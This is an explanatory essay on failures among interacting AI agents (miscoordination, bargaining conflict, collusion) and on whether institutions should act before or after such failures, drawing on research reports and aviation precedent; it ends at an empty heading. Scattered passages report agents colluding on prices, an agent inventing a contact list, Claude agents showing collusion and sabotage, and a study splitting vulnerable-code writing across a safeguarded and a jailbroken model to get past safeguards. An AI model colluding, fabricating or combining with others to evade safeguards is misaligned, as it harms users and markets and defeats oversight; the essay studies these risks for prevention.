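# Preparedness for failures among interacting AI agents: will governments, regulators and companies act before or after the failures are visible?

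## How interacting AI agents fail, and what readiness means

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little human direction. Most agents today run a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, in a loop. The system plans a step, carries it out with the tools its owner has connected, observes the result and plans again. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process insurance claims. Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, whose negotiators are still people. Once suppliers use agents too, the outcome of a negotiation will depend on how two separately built systems react to each other.

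A multi-agent failure is a harm that arises from how agents interact and that checking each agent alone would not reveal. Some of these failures are mundane, as when one agent misreads another's message. Others are strategic, as in bargaining, rivalry or collusion, where agents respond to what they expect other agents to do. It is not yet clear whether governments, regulators and companies will deal with such failures before or after they become visible, and the answer depends partly on the kind of failure.

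### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The Cooperative AI Foundation report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among interacting AI agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' goals agree.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to cooperate. For example, drivers who all want to avoid a crash can still collide if some keep left and others keep right. Hammond's team trained one model on the American rule for letting an ambulance through (pull to the right) and another on the Indian rule (pull to the left). Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

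In a conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate and miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them without being worse for any. For example, an automated assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If everyone's assistant does this, the restaurants will be fully booked but half empty.

Collusion is unwanted cooperation, usually among sellers who ought to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting software widely in 2017. The programs had no channel for communicating with each other, but Hammond and colleagues report that margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Later estimates from the same line of research put the rise at roughly 36% where two or three stations competed. The size of the increase is unsettled, but both sets of estimates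 show that margins rose.

Miscoordination should become rarer as models get better at communicating, but conflict and collusion may not, because they come from incentives. Suppose a seller's agent can supply a part at a cost of 40 and does not know whether the buyer values it at 60 or 100, with equal probability. Asking 60 earns a sure 20. Asking 100 earns 60 half the time, or 30 on average, so a competent agent asks 100, and a more capable one would do the same. If the buyer values the part at 60, they walk away, and the two sides lose a gain of 20 they could have shared. Agents might find ways around this, for instance by disclosing private information in a form the other side can verify, but Hammond and colleagues do not expect general progress in AI to solve the problem by default.

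They also name seven risk factors, conditions that can lead to any of these failures. The factors overlap, and the list is not exhaustive.

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something another does not, which leaves room for deception and failed bargains.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents or their connections can change how the whole group behaves. This heading includes correlated failures, in which many agents go wrong together because they share a model, an environment or a source of information.
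- Selection pressures: training, and people's choices about which agents to keep using, can favour traits such as aggression or deceit.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adjusting to one another can set off feedback loops. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon ended up offering a biology textbook for $24 million.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot bind themselves to a promise miss useful deals, while agents that can bind themselves can also make credible threats.
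- Emergent agency: a group may show abilities or goals that none of its members has. This is the most speculative of the seven; Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced agents.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents make new attacks possible, such as malicious instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next.

### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

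Suppose twenty clinics let their agents renew prescriptions through one shared service, which can handle 10,000 requests a day. Each clinic caps its agent at 800 requests a day. On a normal day each agent sends 300, for a total of 6,000. Then a flu outbreak raises each clinic's demand to 700. Every agent stays under its cap, but together they send 14,000 requests. If the requests arrive evenly from midnight, the service reaches its daily limit soon after 5 p.m., and the remaining 4,000 renewals fail.

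An inspector who examined the agents one at a time would pass all twenty. The safe cap was 500 per clinic (10,000 divided by twenty), and no clinic could have calculated it without knowing how many others there were. If five more clinics joined, the safe cap would drop to 400.

So far this is a correlated failure, in which no agent takes account of any other. It becomes strategic once the agents expect the service to run out. Each then has reason to send its requests early and to renew prescriptions that are not yet due. If twenty agents each reach their cap of 800, they send 16,000 requests. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes the same problem with a pool of credits that resets daily, which no single agent has an incentive to conserve. In GovSim, a 2024 test in which language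 models managed shared fisheries and pastures, even the best model sustained the resource in only 54% of runs. Newer models may well do better, but the incentive to take more has not changed.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves, for a deliberately minimal case, that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. In that case, a forbidden ability requires two ingredients at once and each of two agents holds one, so they can reach the ability only together. A firm that validates its agents one by one and then connects them therefore has no formal guarantee that the combined system is safe.

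The proof does not show how often harm follows in practice, and the evidence on that is experimental. In one study that Hammond and colleagues summarise, researchers split the job of writing vulnerable code between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one whose safeguards they had broken. Single models succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the pair succeeded 43% of the time. A person with bad intentions would have to arrange that split, so the result is stronger evidence about misuse than about accidents.

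Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position*, arguing that the way agents are connected mainly determines whether a system is safe, and that work on aligning single models has the wrong target. They show that changing the order in which agents contribute can dramatically change the output, and that early judgments spread through a group whether or not they are correct. These findings are a good reason to test whole systems, but testing single agents is still useful. Reid and colleagues cite a study of three agents working in sequence, in which a flawed plan from the first agent was the best predictor of failure.

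### Who controls the agents

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier report by the same Australian team (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), found distinctive group failures even where one organisation configures every agent. Involving more organisations changes who can address these failures. The 2026 report sorts deployments into three tiers, according to the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

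Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, sets its permissions and can shut it down. The organisation can still lose control, because agents act faster than staff can review and the record of what happened is spread across the agents' separate histories. In mid-2025, in a public experiment called the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the rest treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it while people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. A firm can also leave this tier without deciding to, as when a customer sends an agent to its help desk, because the firm does not govern that agent.

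Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, such as a contract or a marketplace's terms, and each controls only its own agents. Reid and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a buyer who authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises halfway through a negotiation that the figure should have been $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. Each firm's logs also cover only its own systems, which makes attribution harder, that is, establishing which agents, and which people or firms behind them, caused an outcome.

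In open environments, the agents have no common authority. A firm may not know who is behind the agent its own agent is dealing with, or whether the other party is an agent. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners. An agent that cheats can come back under a new name. A firm can restrict its own agent and treat all others as untrustworthy, but no single operator can stop a failure that spreads through shared infrastructure.

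Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms and concluded that, in mid-2026, organisations rarely connected agents to each other deliberately. This suggests there is still time to prepare, but nobody knows how much, because consumers' own agents have already begun to act as customers.

### The response delay

Readiness comes down to time. The response delay is the time from the start of a failure to a remedy in force, and it has four parts:

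response delay = detection + attribution + decision + taking effect

In the clinic example, suppose that staff notice the failed renewals within an hour. Every clinic's log shows its agent within its cap, so finding the cause takes three days of comparing records. Agreeing on new caps takes two weeks, and installing them takes four days. The delay totals three weeks, and a perfect alarm would have shortened it by one hour.

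The clinics would have saved far more if they had agreed in advance on a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses or limits activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. The service would then have begun rationing requests at, say, 8,000, before anyone knew the cause. So the four parts don't always have to happen in order. A stopgap can come before attribution, though a lasting remedy usually has to wait for it.

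How much damage a delay does depends on how the harm grows. If the outbreak lasts, the clinics lose 4,000 renewals a day, and halving the delay halves the loss. Halving the delay can matter far more when harm spreads from agent to agent. If every compromised agent passes a malicious instruction to one new agent per round, the number of compromised agents doubles each round, reaching about a thousand after ten rounds and passing a million after twenty. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which a single doctored image could spread through a network of up to a million agents at roughly this pace. A remedy that begins with a meeting will probably come too late for a failure that spreads this fast.

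### Visible to whom

Whether a failure is detected depends on who is looking. An agent's operator sees its logs, which may look normal, as the clinics' did. If the agents are colluding, the operator profits and has little reason to investigate. A regulator sees what firms report and what it can measure across a market, and sometimes the pattern shows only in the market-wide data. The public may feel a harm without seeing its cause. For example, German drivers could see the price of petrol but not how the software had arrived at it.

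Reid and colleagues point out that the main collections of AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, record harms only once they are public, and that firms seldom share the failures they discover internally. A year with few recorded incidents could therefore mean that little went wrong, that companies fixed problems privately, or that nobody noticed them.

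### Three views on when to act

Some people think governments and companies should act before failures appear, because some failures will move faster than institutions can respond without preparation. They include Hammond and colleagues, who call for urgent work on evaluating and preparing for these risks. Others think institutions should learn from failures as they appear, since rules written in advance are likely to target the wrong ones. A third group would trust companies to correct themselves, arguing that the firms running the agents see trouble first and lose customers over it.

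Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether there will be a warning shot, a limited harm that shows a larger danger early enough to act on it, and whether the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was one. They also disagree about whether anyone can write useful rules for failures that nobody has yet seen, and whether the firms that could fix a failure also suffer the harm it causes, which in the petrol case they did not. Another dispute is over which part of the response delay is the longest, which matters because faster detection achieves little if nobody has the power to act on what it finds.

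## The case for acting before failures are seen

People who want early action disagree about how large the danger is. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, worries about the most powerful future systems. Its research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), concerns AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In an essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin and two colleagues (2025) consider agents that states might soon use in laboratories, government offices and cyber defence. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funded that essay, is interested in both kinds of system.

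Their shared argument has four steps. First, agents that faithfully serve their owners can still fail to reach a deal. Second, making the agents more intelligent does not remove the cause. Third, developers can reduce the problem while building the agents. Fourth, the first serious failure may be too large, or come too late, for anyone to learn from it. The first three steps hold up fairly well, at least as claims about what can happen. The urgency depends on the fourth, which has the least evidence.

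### Faithful agents can still fail to make a deal

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges uses the Cuban Missile Crisis as an analogy. The American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, but they came close to it because they nearly failed to reach an agreement. Similarly, two AI systems could each do exactly what their owners want and still end up in a conflict that neither owner wants.

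Suppose two companies' agents have to divide 100 units of capacity in a data centre that both companies paid for. One agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the other refuses, the companies go to court, and the dispute leaves each side with the equivalent of 20 units. Any split that gives both sides more than 20 is therefore better than the dispute. The proposer offers 40, but the responder's owner has committed it to refuse anything below 45, so it refuses. The offer was only 5 units too low, but the responder ends up with 20 units less than it would have had under the deal, and the proposer with 40 less.

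The responder had a good reason to make the commitment, even though it looks foolish afterwards. If everyone knew that the responder would take anything better than a dispute, it would get offers of 21. People behave similarly in the ultimatum game, an experiment in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other can only accept or refuse. Responders typically refuse very uneven splits even though refusing costs them money. Torges suggests that agents could pick up such commitments by imitating people, or in training environments where the commitments were beneficial.

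It is less obvious why the proposer offered only 40. If it had known about the commitment and been free to adjust, it would have offered 45 and kept 55. The two possible explanations correspond to the two problems that most worry the Center on Long-Term Risk.

### Incompatible ideas of fairness

The proposer may also be committed to a rule. Perhaps its company paid 60% of the costs, and its developer trained it to insist on shares in proportion to what each side paid. The responder's developer preferred something closer to equal shares. Both rules are defensible, but no split satisfies both. Torges calls this a mixed-motive coordination problem, in which both sides want an agreement but prefer different ones among several good options.

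*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows how easily reasonable rules conflict. Two people want to go to a concert together. The first prefers Bach and the second Stravinsky, and going alone is worth nothing to either. The table gives the value of each outcome to each person, including the average value if they choose the concert by coin toss.

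| Outcome | First person | Second person | Total | Smaller share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hear Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both hear Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A coin toss decides | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A rule that maximises the total value selects Bach, one that favours the worse-off person selects Stravinsky, and one from the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of the two values, selects the coin toss. If the game were symmetric, with values of 3 and 2 for one concert and 2 and 3 for the other, every impartial rule would select the coin toss. The rules therefore disagree only when the situation is asymmetric, as most commercial deals are.

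Stastny's team then trained agents separately, using methods that usually produce cooperation, and had them play small games of this kind. One method teaches an agent to cooperate until its partner departs from the expected behaviour, and then to punish the partner. Two such agents with different ideas of fairness can each mistake the other's fair play for cheating, and in lopsided games the agents often failed to cooperate. Agents that could switch between several norms did significantly better, but some failures remained because an agent that adapts too readily gives a stubborn partner an incentive to insist on the norm that partner prefers. These results from simple learning systems in toy games show that the problem can occur, but they are weak evidence about how often it would occur among agents built on large language models.

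### Incompatible beliefs

The other explanation is that the proposer thought the responder was bluffing. Clifton's *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020) calls this the prior selection problem. A prior is what an agent believes before it sees the evidence. Clifton's example is a threat that one side may or may not have committed itself to carrying out, and the same reasoning applies to the data centre.

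Suppose the proposer is choosing between an offer of 40 and an offer of 45, and a responder without a commitment would accept 40. Offering 45 earns a sure 55. Offering 40 earns 60 if the responder is bluffing and 20 if it is not. If the proposer thinks the commitment is real with probability p, then

value of offering 40 = 60(1 − p) + 20p = 60 − 40p

This is more than 55 whenever p is below 1/8.

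Now suppose the proposer puts p at 5%, while the responder believes that the proposer puts it at 30%. The responder commits and expects an offer of 45. The proposer expects a bluff and offers 40. Neither has miscalculated, but both get 20. They would have avoided the conflict if they had held the same belief about p and known that they did. If their shared estimate had been above 1/8, the proposer would have offered 45, and if it had been below 1/8, the responder would have foreseen the offer of 40 and not committed.

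The two beliefs may not converge with experience, because an agent cannot easily learn from ordinary dealings what another agent would do in a rare confrontation. An agent's starting belief might come from the partners it happened to meet in training, or even from the random numbers that initialised its neural network.

### Why greater intelligence may not be enough

Political scientists have long asked why rational states go to war when a settlement would leave both sides better off. The standard answers, from James Fearon in 1995, are that states hide information about their strength and cannot bind themselves to keep a settlement. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, accept that very capable AI systems might handle both problems better than people do, by letting a rival inspect copies of themselves or by jointly building a successor system whose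 goal is to carry out a treaty.

Such systems might even settle a dispute over something they cannot divide. Clifton's agenda describes two countries that agree on their odds of winning a war and let a trusted simulation of the war decide who gets a territory. If the territory is worth 100 to each side, the odds are even and a real war would do 30 in damage to each side, fighting is worth an expected 20 to each side and the simulation is worth an expected 50.

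These abilities do not solve the problem of incompatible commitments, because an agent sometimes has to commit before it knows what others have committed to. They could make it worse, because agents that can bind themselves more easily may be more tempted to do it first. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but if both drivers do this at the same moment, they crash. AI systems might also be able to start destructive conflicts some time before they can prove their intentions to one another.

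Torges gives two reasons to doubt that agents would recognise these problems and agree on a procedure for resolving their differences. First, any procedure will favour one side, so the agents would have to bargain over the procedure, then over how to choose it, and so on. Second, training is not guaranteed to favour agents who would look for such a procedure.

The first reply is weaker than it seems, because people face the same regress and often escape it by flipping a coin or going to a judge. The second reply is stronger, because an agent that settles easily tends to get worse deals, so its owner may prefer a tougher agent.

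A proposal by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Clifton and colleagues recommend as an example of useful work, shows how far an agent can compromise without inviting exploitation. The responder sometimes accepts an offer it considers unfair, but rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. In the data centre example, the responder would accept 40 slightly less than 7/8 of the time. The proposer would then expect slightly under 55 (7/8 of 60 plus 1/8 of 20), which is no better than the 55 it would keep by offering 45. A proposer who offers 40 anyway, because it sincerely thinks 40 is fair, now gets a deal about seven times in eight instead of never. Some conflicts remain because the responder would be exploitable if it accepted such offers more often.

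### What developers could settle in advance

According to Torges, these failures are much more likely when developers build their systems independently. An agent learns to get along with the partners it meets in training, but its future partners may be different. Upbringing similarly shapes how people deal with others. In the ultimatum game, average offers from Western university students usually fall between 42% and 48% of the money, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies also find that people cooperate less with players from other cultures than with players from their own. Torges treats this finding as weak evidence, since distrust of strangers would produce the same result.

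The main argument for acting during development is lock-in. Later, an agent's idea of fairness may be part of learned behaviour that is hard to find or change, or the agent may have made a commitment it cannot take back. Developers who act early also do not yet know which rule would favour them. If the two companies had chosen a rule for dividing the data centre before they knew who would pay more, neither would have had much reason to fight over it. Rival developers would still have to do some bargaining, but they would be less sure what they stood to gain or lose, and their shared interest in avoiding a disaster would be clear.

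They could share guidelines for the feedback that people give to agents in bargaining exercises without agreeing on everything else. Clifton suggests that they might agree only on a procedure for the highest-stakes encounters, including a shared method for estimating from public evidence whether a threat is real. A commenter on Clifton's post objected that the underlying difficulty is simply that the agents do not know enough about their partners. If so, better disclosure could solve part of the problem without any agreement on fairness.

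SIPRI has a more practical version of the same idea. Boulanin and colleagues point out that no framework requires or even enables companies to test how their agents behave with other companies' agents. They propose neutral test environments and behavioural norms for dealings between agents. Progress has been slow since that proposal in 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* looked at system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models. Apart from some basic tests in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5, the only multi-agent evaluation it found was Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses.

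A drawback of joint testing is that it gives every developer a reason to release early. If every new system has to work well with those already in use, the first developer's norms become the standard.

### When the first failure comes too late

In the data centre case, the companies would be annoyed and would change their agents' instructions before the next negotiation. They could learn from the failure because they would negotiate again. The Center on Long-Term Risk has in mind agents that bargain over territory, backed by highly destructive weapons. Torges considers whether such agents would fight a limited war and then resume negotiating, and replies that the weapons or an irrevocable commitment might prevent this.

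SIPRI describes a more immediate scenario in which two states deploy AI agents, one to attack networks and one to defend them. The attacker learns that more aggressive attacks get it further, the defender learns that hitting back works better than waiting, and the exchange escalates until it does damage outside the network. The essay adds that this could happen if human oversight and procedures for managing escalation are inadequate, so the outcome depends on what people have prepared. But it gives no case in which AI agents have done this. Its main historical precedent for accidental harm is the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped cause a 15-minute plunge in the American stock market. Regulators were able to study the crash afterwards, so it is a poor example of a failure that leaves no chance to learn from it.

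A failure could also develop too gradually for any single event to alarm people and prompt a response. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and ten carry on and return with full holds. Next time, fewer boats will turn back. Bariach and Law fear that well-behaved agents will lose out to less scrupulous ones in the same way, because agents don't yet have an equivalent of the reputations, norms and laws that restrain people.

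Even when everyone involved understands a warning, there may be nobody with the authority to coordinate a response, which is a different problem from failed bargaining. In principle, such an authority could be created after the first failures. The case for creating it earlier is that this takes time, particularly if nobody has authority over the whole system. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly, while nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms. SIPRI argues that adding safeguards after a technology has spread is often expensive and cumbersome. That is plausible, though SIPRI's essay offers no figures.

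### How much depends on future systems

The catastrophic version of the argument depends on agents that control things of enormous value and can make irrevocable commitments. Lock-in is also more plausible for such agents than for today's. A company that dislikes how its purchasing agent negotiates can often rewrite the instructions in an afternoon. Many agents also run on a handful of language models trained on much the same human writing, so they may share more conventions than the separately trained agents in the 2021 experiments. That shared background does not always prevent failures, though. In the ambulance experiment by Hammond and colleagues, the two models blocked the road after they had learned different traffic rules.

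The more modest claim, that well-behaved agents can do badly together, does not depend on future systems. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of its Claude agents. The agents worked together efficiently when they could treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear answer. They had trouble when they had to deal with one another as lasting peers with their own goals, as they must when bargaining. All the agents came from one developer, so the experiments do not test how agents built separately by rival companies interact.

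The gap between today's systems and the dangerous ones is also uncertain and may shrink quickly. In 2025 SIPRI could still describe agents as limited to fairly simple tasks such as booking flights and managing calendars, but that description was out of date a year later.

Early action can also go wrong, as Clifton acknowledges. Research on how to make commitments credible could make threats more effective, and naive use of formal models arguably did more harm than good in Cold War strategy. These risks are a reason to choose the first measures carefully. Testing different companies' agents together carries less of that risk than giving agents stronger ways to bind themselves, and it would be useful even if the worst cases never happened.

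## The case for learning from failures as they appear

Anyone writing a rule in advance has to predict what the failure will look like. In 2017 a regulator worried about collusion between pricing programs might sensibly have banned the programs from sending each other messages. That ban would not have helped German drivers, because the petrol stations' programs sent no such messages. People who want to learn from failures expect many early rules for AI agents to target the wrong behaviour in the same way. They would rather governments got better at noticing failures, limiting the damage and changing the rules quickly afterwards.

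### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston, described the general problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about the harm it will do to justify controlling it. By the time the harm is clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that many scholars cite this dilemma without engaging with Collingridge's answer to it.

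The Collingridge dilemma by itself supports early action as much as late action. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the bioethicist Wendell Wallach, who concluded that managing a technology "upstream" is better than regulating it after it is entrenched or something has gone badly wrong.

Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are inexpensive to correct. The "control cost" of a decision is the expense of correcting it if it turns out to be a mistake. A decision is insensitive to error if people can find and fix the mistake quickly and lose little in the meantime. This usually means keeping alternatives available and relying on many small units instead of a few large ones. If the twenty clinics in the earlier example could also renew prescriptions by phone, they would lose some staff time during an overload at the shared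 service instead of 4,000 renewals a day. But they would have to pay for a backup they rarely use.

Collingridge also wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to identify them in advance. This omission matters for interacting agents because they can harm people who have no dealings with the agents' owners.

History gives some support to acting late. Edward Parson observes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) that industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, but that controls on familiar kinds of pollution eventually caught up. In the United States, tighter controls helped cut estimated deaths from coal-fired power stations from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, though by these estimates many thousands of people died while the controls were catching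 up.

According to Parson, late control worked in such cases because scientists already understood how the pollution did harm. It also depended on nature withstanding the pollution until controls came. Governments had more trouble with newly discovered kinds of harm, such as the damage chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer, and with technologies whose effects depend heavily on how people respond to them.

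Interacting agents can cause old problems, such as overloaded services and price collusion, but it is hard to predict how agents and their owners will adapt to one another. Parson doesn't think this kind of uncertainty justifies waiting, so on this view adaptive regulation can begin before the first failure. If waiting risks serious harm, Parson would accept earlier and broader controls than may turn out to be necessary, provided that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learn.

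### When an early rule pays

A simple comparison shows where the three views disagree. Acting early pays if

(chance of the failure) × (chance that the early rule fits it) × (harm avoided) > cost of the rule

In an invented example, a rule about how agents share a service would cost firms $4 million. The failure it is meant to prevent has a 30% chance of happening, the rule has a 40% chance of fitting that failure, and a rule that fits would avoid $50 million of harm. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.4 × $50 million = $6 million, which is more than the cost, so the rule is worth having. The answer changes easily, as the other invented cases in this table show.

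| Case | Chance of failure | Chance that the rule fits | Harm avoided ($ million) | Expected benefit ($ million) | Worth $4 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.3 | 0.4 | 50 | 6 | Yes |
| The failure is harder to foresee | 0.3 | 0.2 | 50 | 3 | No |
| Companies prevent most such failures | 0.1 | 0.4 | 50 | 2 | No |
| Regulators respond faster | 0.3 | 0.4 | 20 | 2.4 | No |
| The failure is catastrophic | 0.3 | 0.05 | 500 | 7.5 | Yes |

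People who want to learn from failures mainly doubt that an early rule will fit the failures that occur. Those who trust companies to correct themselves think a serious failure is less likely. Advocates of early action emphasise the harm, because the risk of a large enough disaster can justify even a rule that probably will not fit.

The harm avoided by an early rule should include only the harm that a later remedy would not have prevented. If the failure causes $5 million of damage a month and a remedy takes ten months, an early rule that fits the failure saves $50 million. If the remedy takes four months, the early rule saves $20 million and is no longer worth its cost. A government that responds faster therefore has less need to guess correctly in advance.

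The cost of the rule also depends on how easily the government can withdraw it. Suppose the rule has only a 20% chance of fitting, but a $1 million trial would show whether it fits, and firms would pay the other $3 million only if it did. The expected cost falls to $1.6 million (1 + 0.2 × 3), which is less than the expected benefit of $3 million, so the rule is worth trying even though it was not worth adopting permanently for $4 million. However, if no failure occurs during the trial, the trial may show that the rule is a nuisance without showing whether it would have stopped the failure.

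### Preparing without predicting

Some preparations don't depend on knowing which failure will happen. The clinics' phone line would help whether the service was overloaded, an attacker corrupted it, or the power went out. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call this resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026).

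Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for resilience as part of a broader position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They value existing institutions as a source of stability but think those institutions need serious reform. They see alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as only one of several defences. Resilience, they say, is the most neglected of these defences and "must become central".

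They do not advise waiting. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to protecting the status quo for its own sake. For example, if clinical trials delay new drugs that AI helps to discover, they want to know how to make the trials faster and more efficient. They are also starting a research organisation to measure AI's progress and effects, partly to get early warnings.

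Their position is about AI in general, but it is relevant to interacting agents. If organisations change slowly, they may also connect their agents slowly, and the first failures may be small. However, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that the adoption of AI in American critical infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is cybersecurity. When malicious programs spread over the internet and caused billions of dollars of damage, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at distributing fixes, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. By contrast, the American government tried to control encryption early because it feared that criminals would use it to hide their communications. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions,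 and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition to safer computers was not painless, and they think government action might have reduced the harm. For a time, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. The precedent also concerns misuse. It applies quite well to a malicious instruction spreading between agents, but less well to two agents that fail to reach a deal, since neither agent contains a flaw to repair.

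Governments have also invested too little in resilience so far. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that resilience requires laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. RAND, an American research organisation, argues that the effort is in governments' own interest, because the value a country gets from AI will depend on what remains after the costs of accidents, misuse and contagion.

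### How aviation learned from accidents

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. AOPA, an association of American pilots, reports that United Airlines had also told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that its crews found such clearances confusing, but the FAA did not know what to do with the information.

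In 1975 the FAA set up a reporting programme, but it received no reports in its first six months. The pilots' union objected to giving the information to the regulator, so NASA became the neutral recipient. NASA's system opened on 15 April 1976 and has since collected more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts.

Two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people and led to another round of changes. The following year, the FAA and the industry formed a joint safety team. The team aimed to cut fatal accidents by 80%, according to ASIAS, a programme that pools safety data from government and airlines. NASA reports that the team's members analysed some 500 accidents and thousands of lesser incidents. The fatality risk of American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). New aircraft and regulations also contributed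 to this fall.

The safety team also corrected its remedies. Terrain warnings had helped nearly eliminate crashes like that of Flight 514, but they sometimes sounded when there was no danger, and pilots were learning to ignore them. Airlines' voluntary safety data revealed the problem, and the team found ways to reduce the false alarms.

When aviation investigators learned from crashes, though, they were improving a system that already contained many precautions. Parson attributes aviation's safety to layers of backup, standardised designs, competent operators and wide agreement that strict control is necessary. A company that runs all its own agents could copy much of this, but doing so would be far harder in an open environment, where nobody can impose a common standard.

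### What learning requires

The main objection is that people can learn only from failures they survive, notice and see more than once. An armed conflict might leave no second chance, and collusion can go unnoticed for years. The aviation team had hundreds of accidents to compare, but the first major failure among agents might be unlike anything before it.

Institutions can make these conditions more common. Companies can start with small deployments and limit what each agent may spend or send, so that early failures do less damage. They can also study near misses, which are much more frequent than accidents. NASA generally receives more than 10,000 aviation safety reports a month. Even a single large failure can be informative if it leaves detailed records, as the 2010 flash crash did.

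But near misses help only if somebody acts on them. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), from the US accident investigator, the NTSB, calls it the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001. FlightGlobal reported that the NTSB had found 15,214 records of aircraft and helicopters coming close to one another near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) notes that the first estimates conflicted with later ones, so the number is uncertain. The NTSB included the Federal Aviation Administration's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations in the probable cause. Better detection would not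 have helped much, because the data was already available and the delay was in deciding what to do about it.

Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to report near misses, because they would be in the plane if it crashed. A firm whose agents collude has an incentive not to report it. Aircraft change slowly, so a lesson from one crash can remain useful for decades. Companies replace AI models so often that a fix for one model may not suit the next. Lessons about incentives should last longer, because new models often face the same incentives.

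Parson describes a precedent for pausing work when a failure might not be survivable. In the 1970s some biologists feared that organisms with modified DNA could spread disastrously. Researchers stopped the work while experts assessed the risk, then resumed it under tighter laboratory rules, and no disaster followed. Parson admits that this could be due to either good management or luck. The pause was relatively easy to arrange because the scientists depended on public funding and belonged to a small, closely connected group. The companies and individuals who run AI agents are far more numerous, and most do not depend on public funding.

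## The case that AI companies will correct the failures themselves

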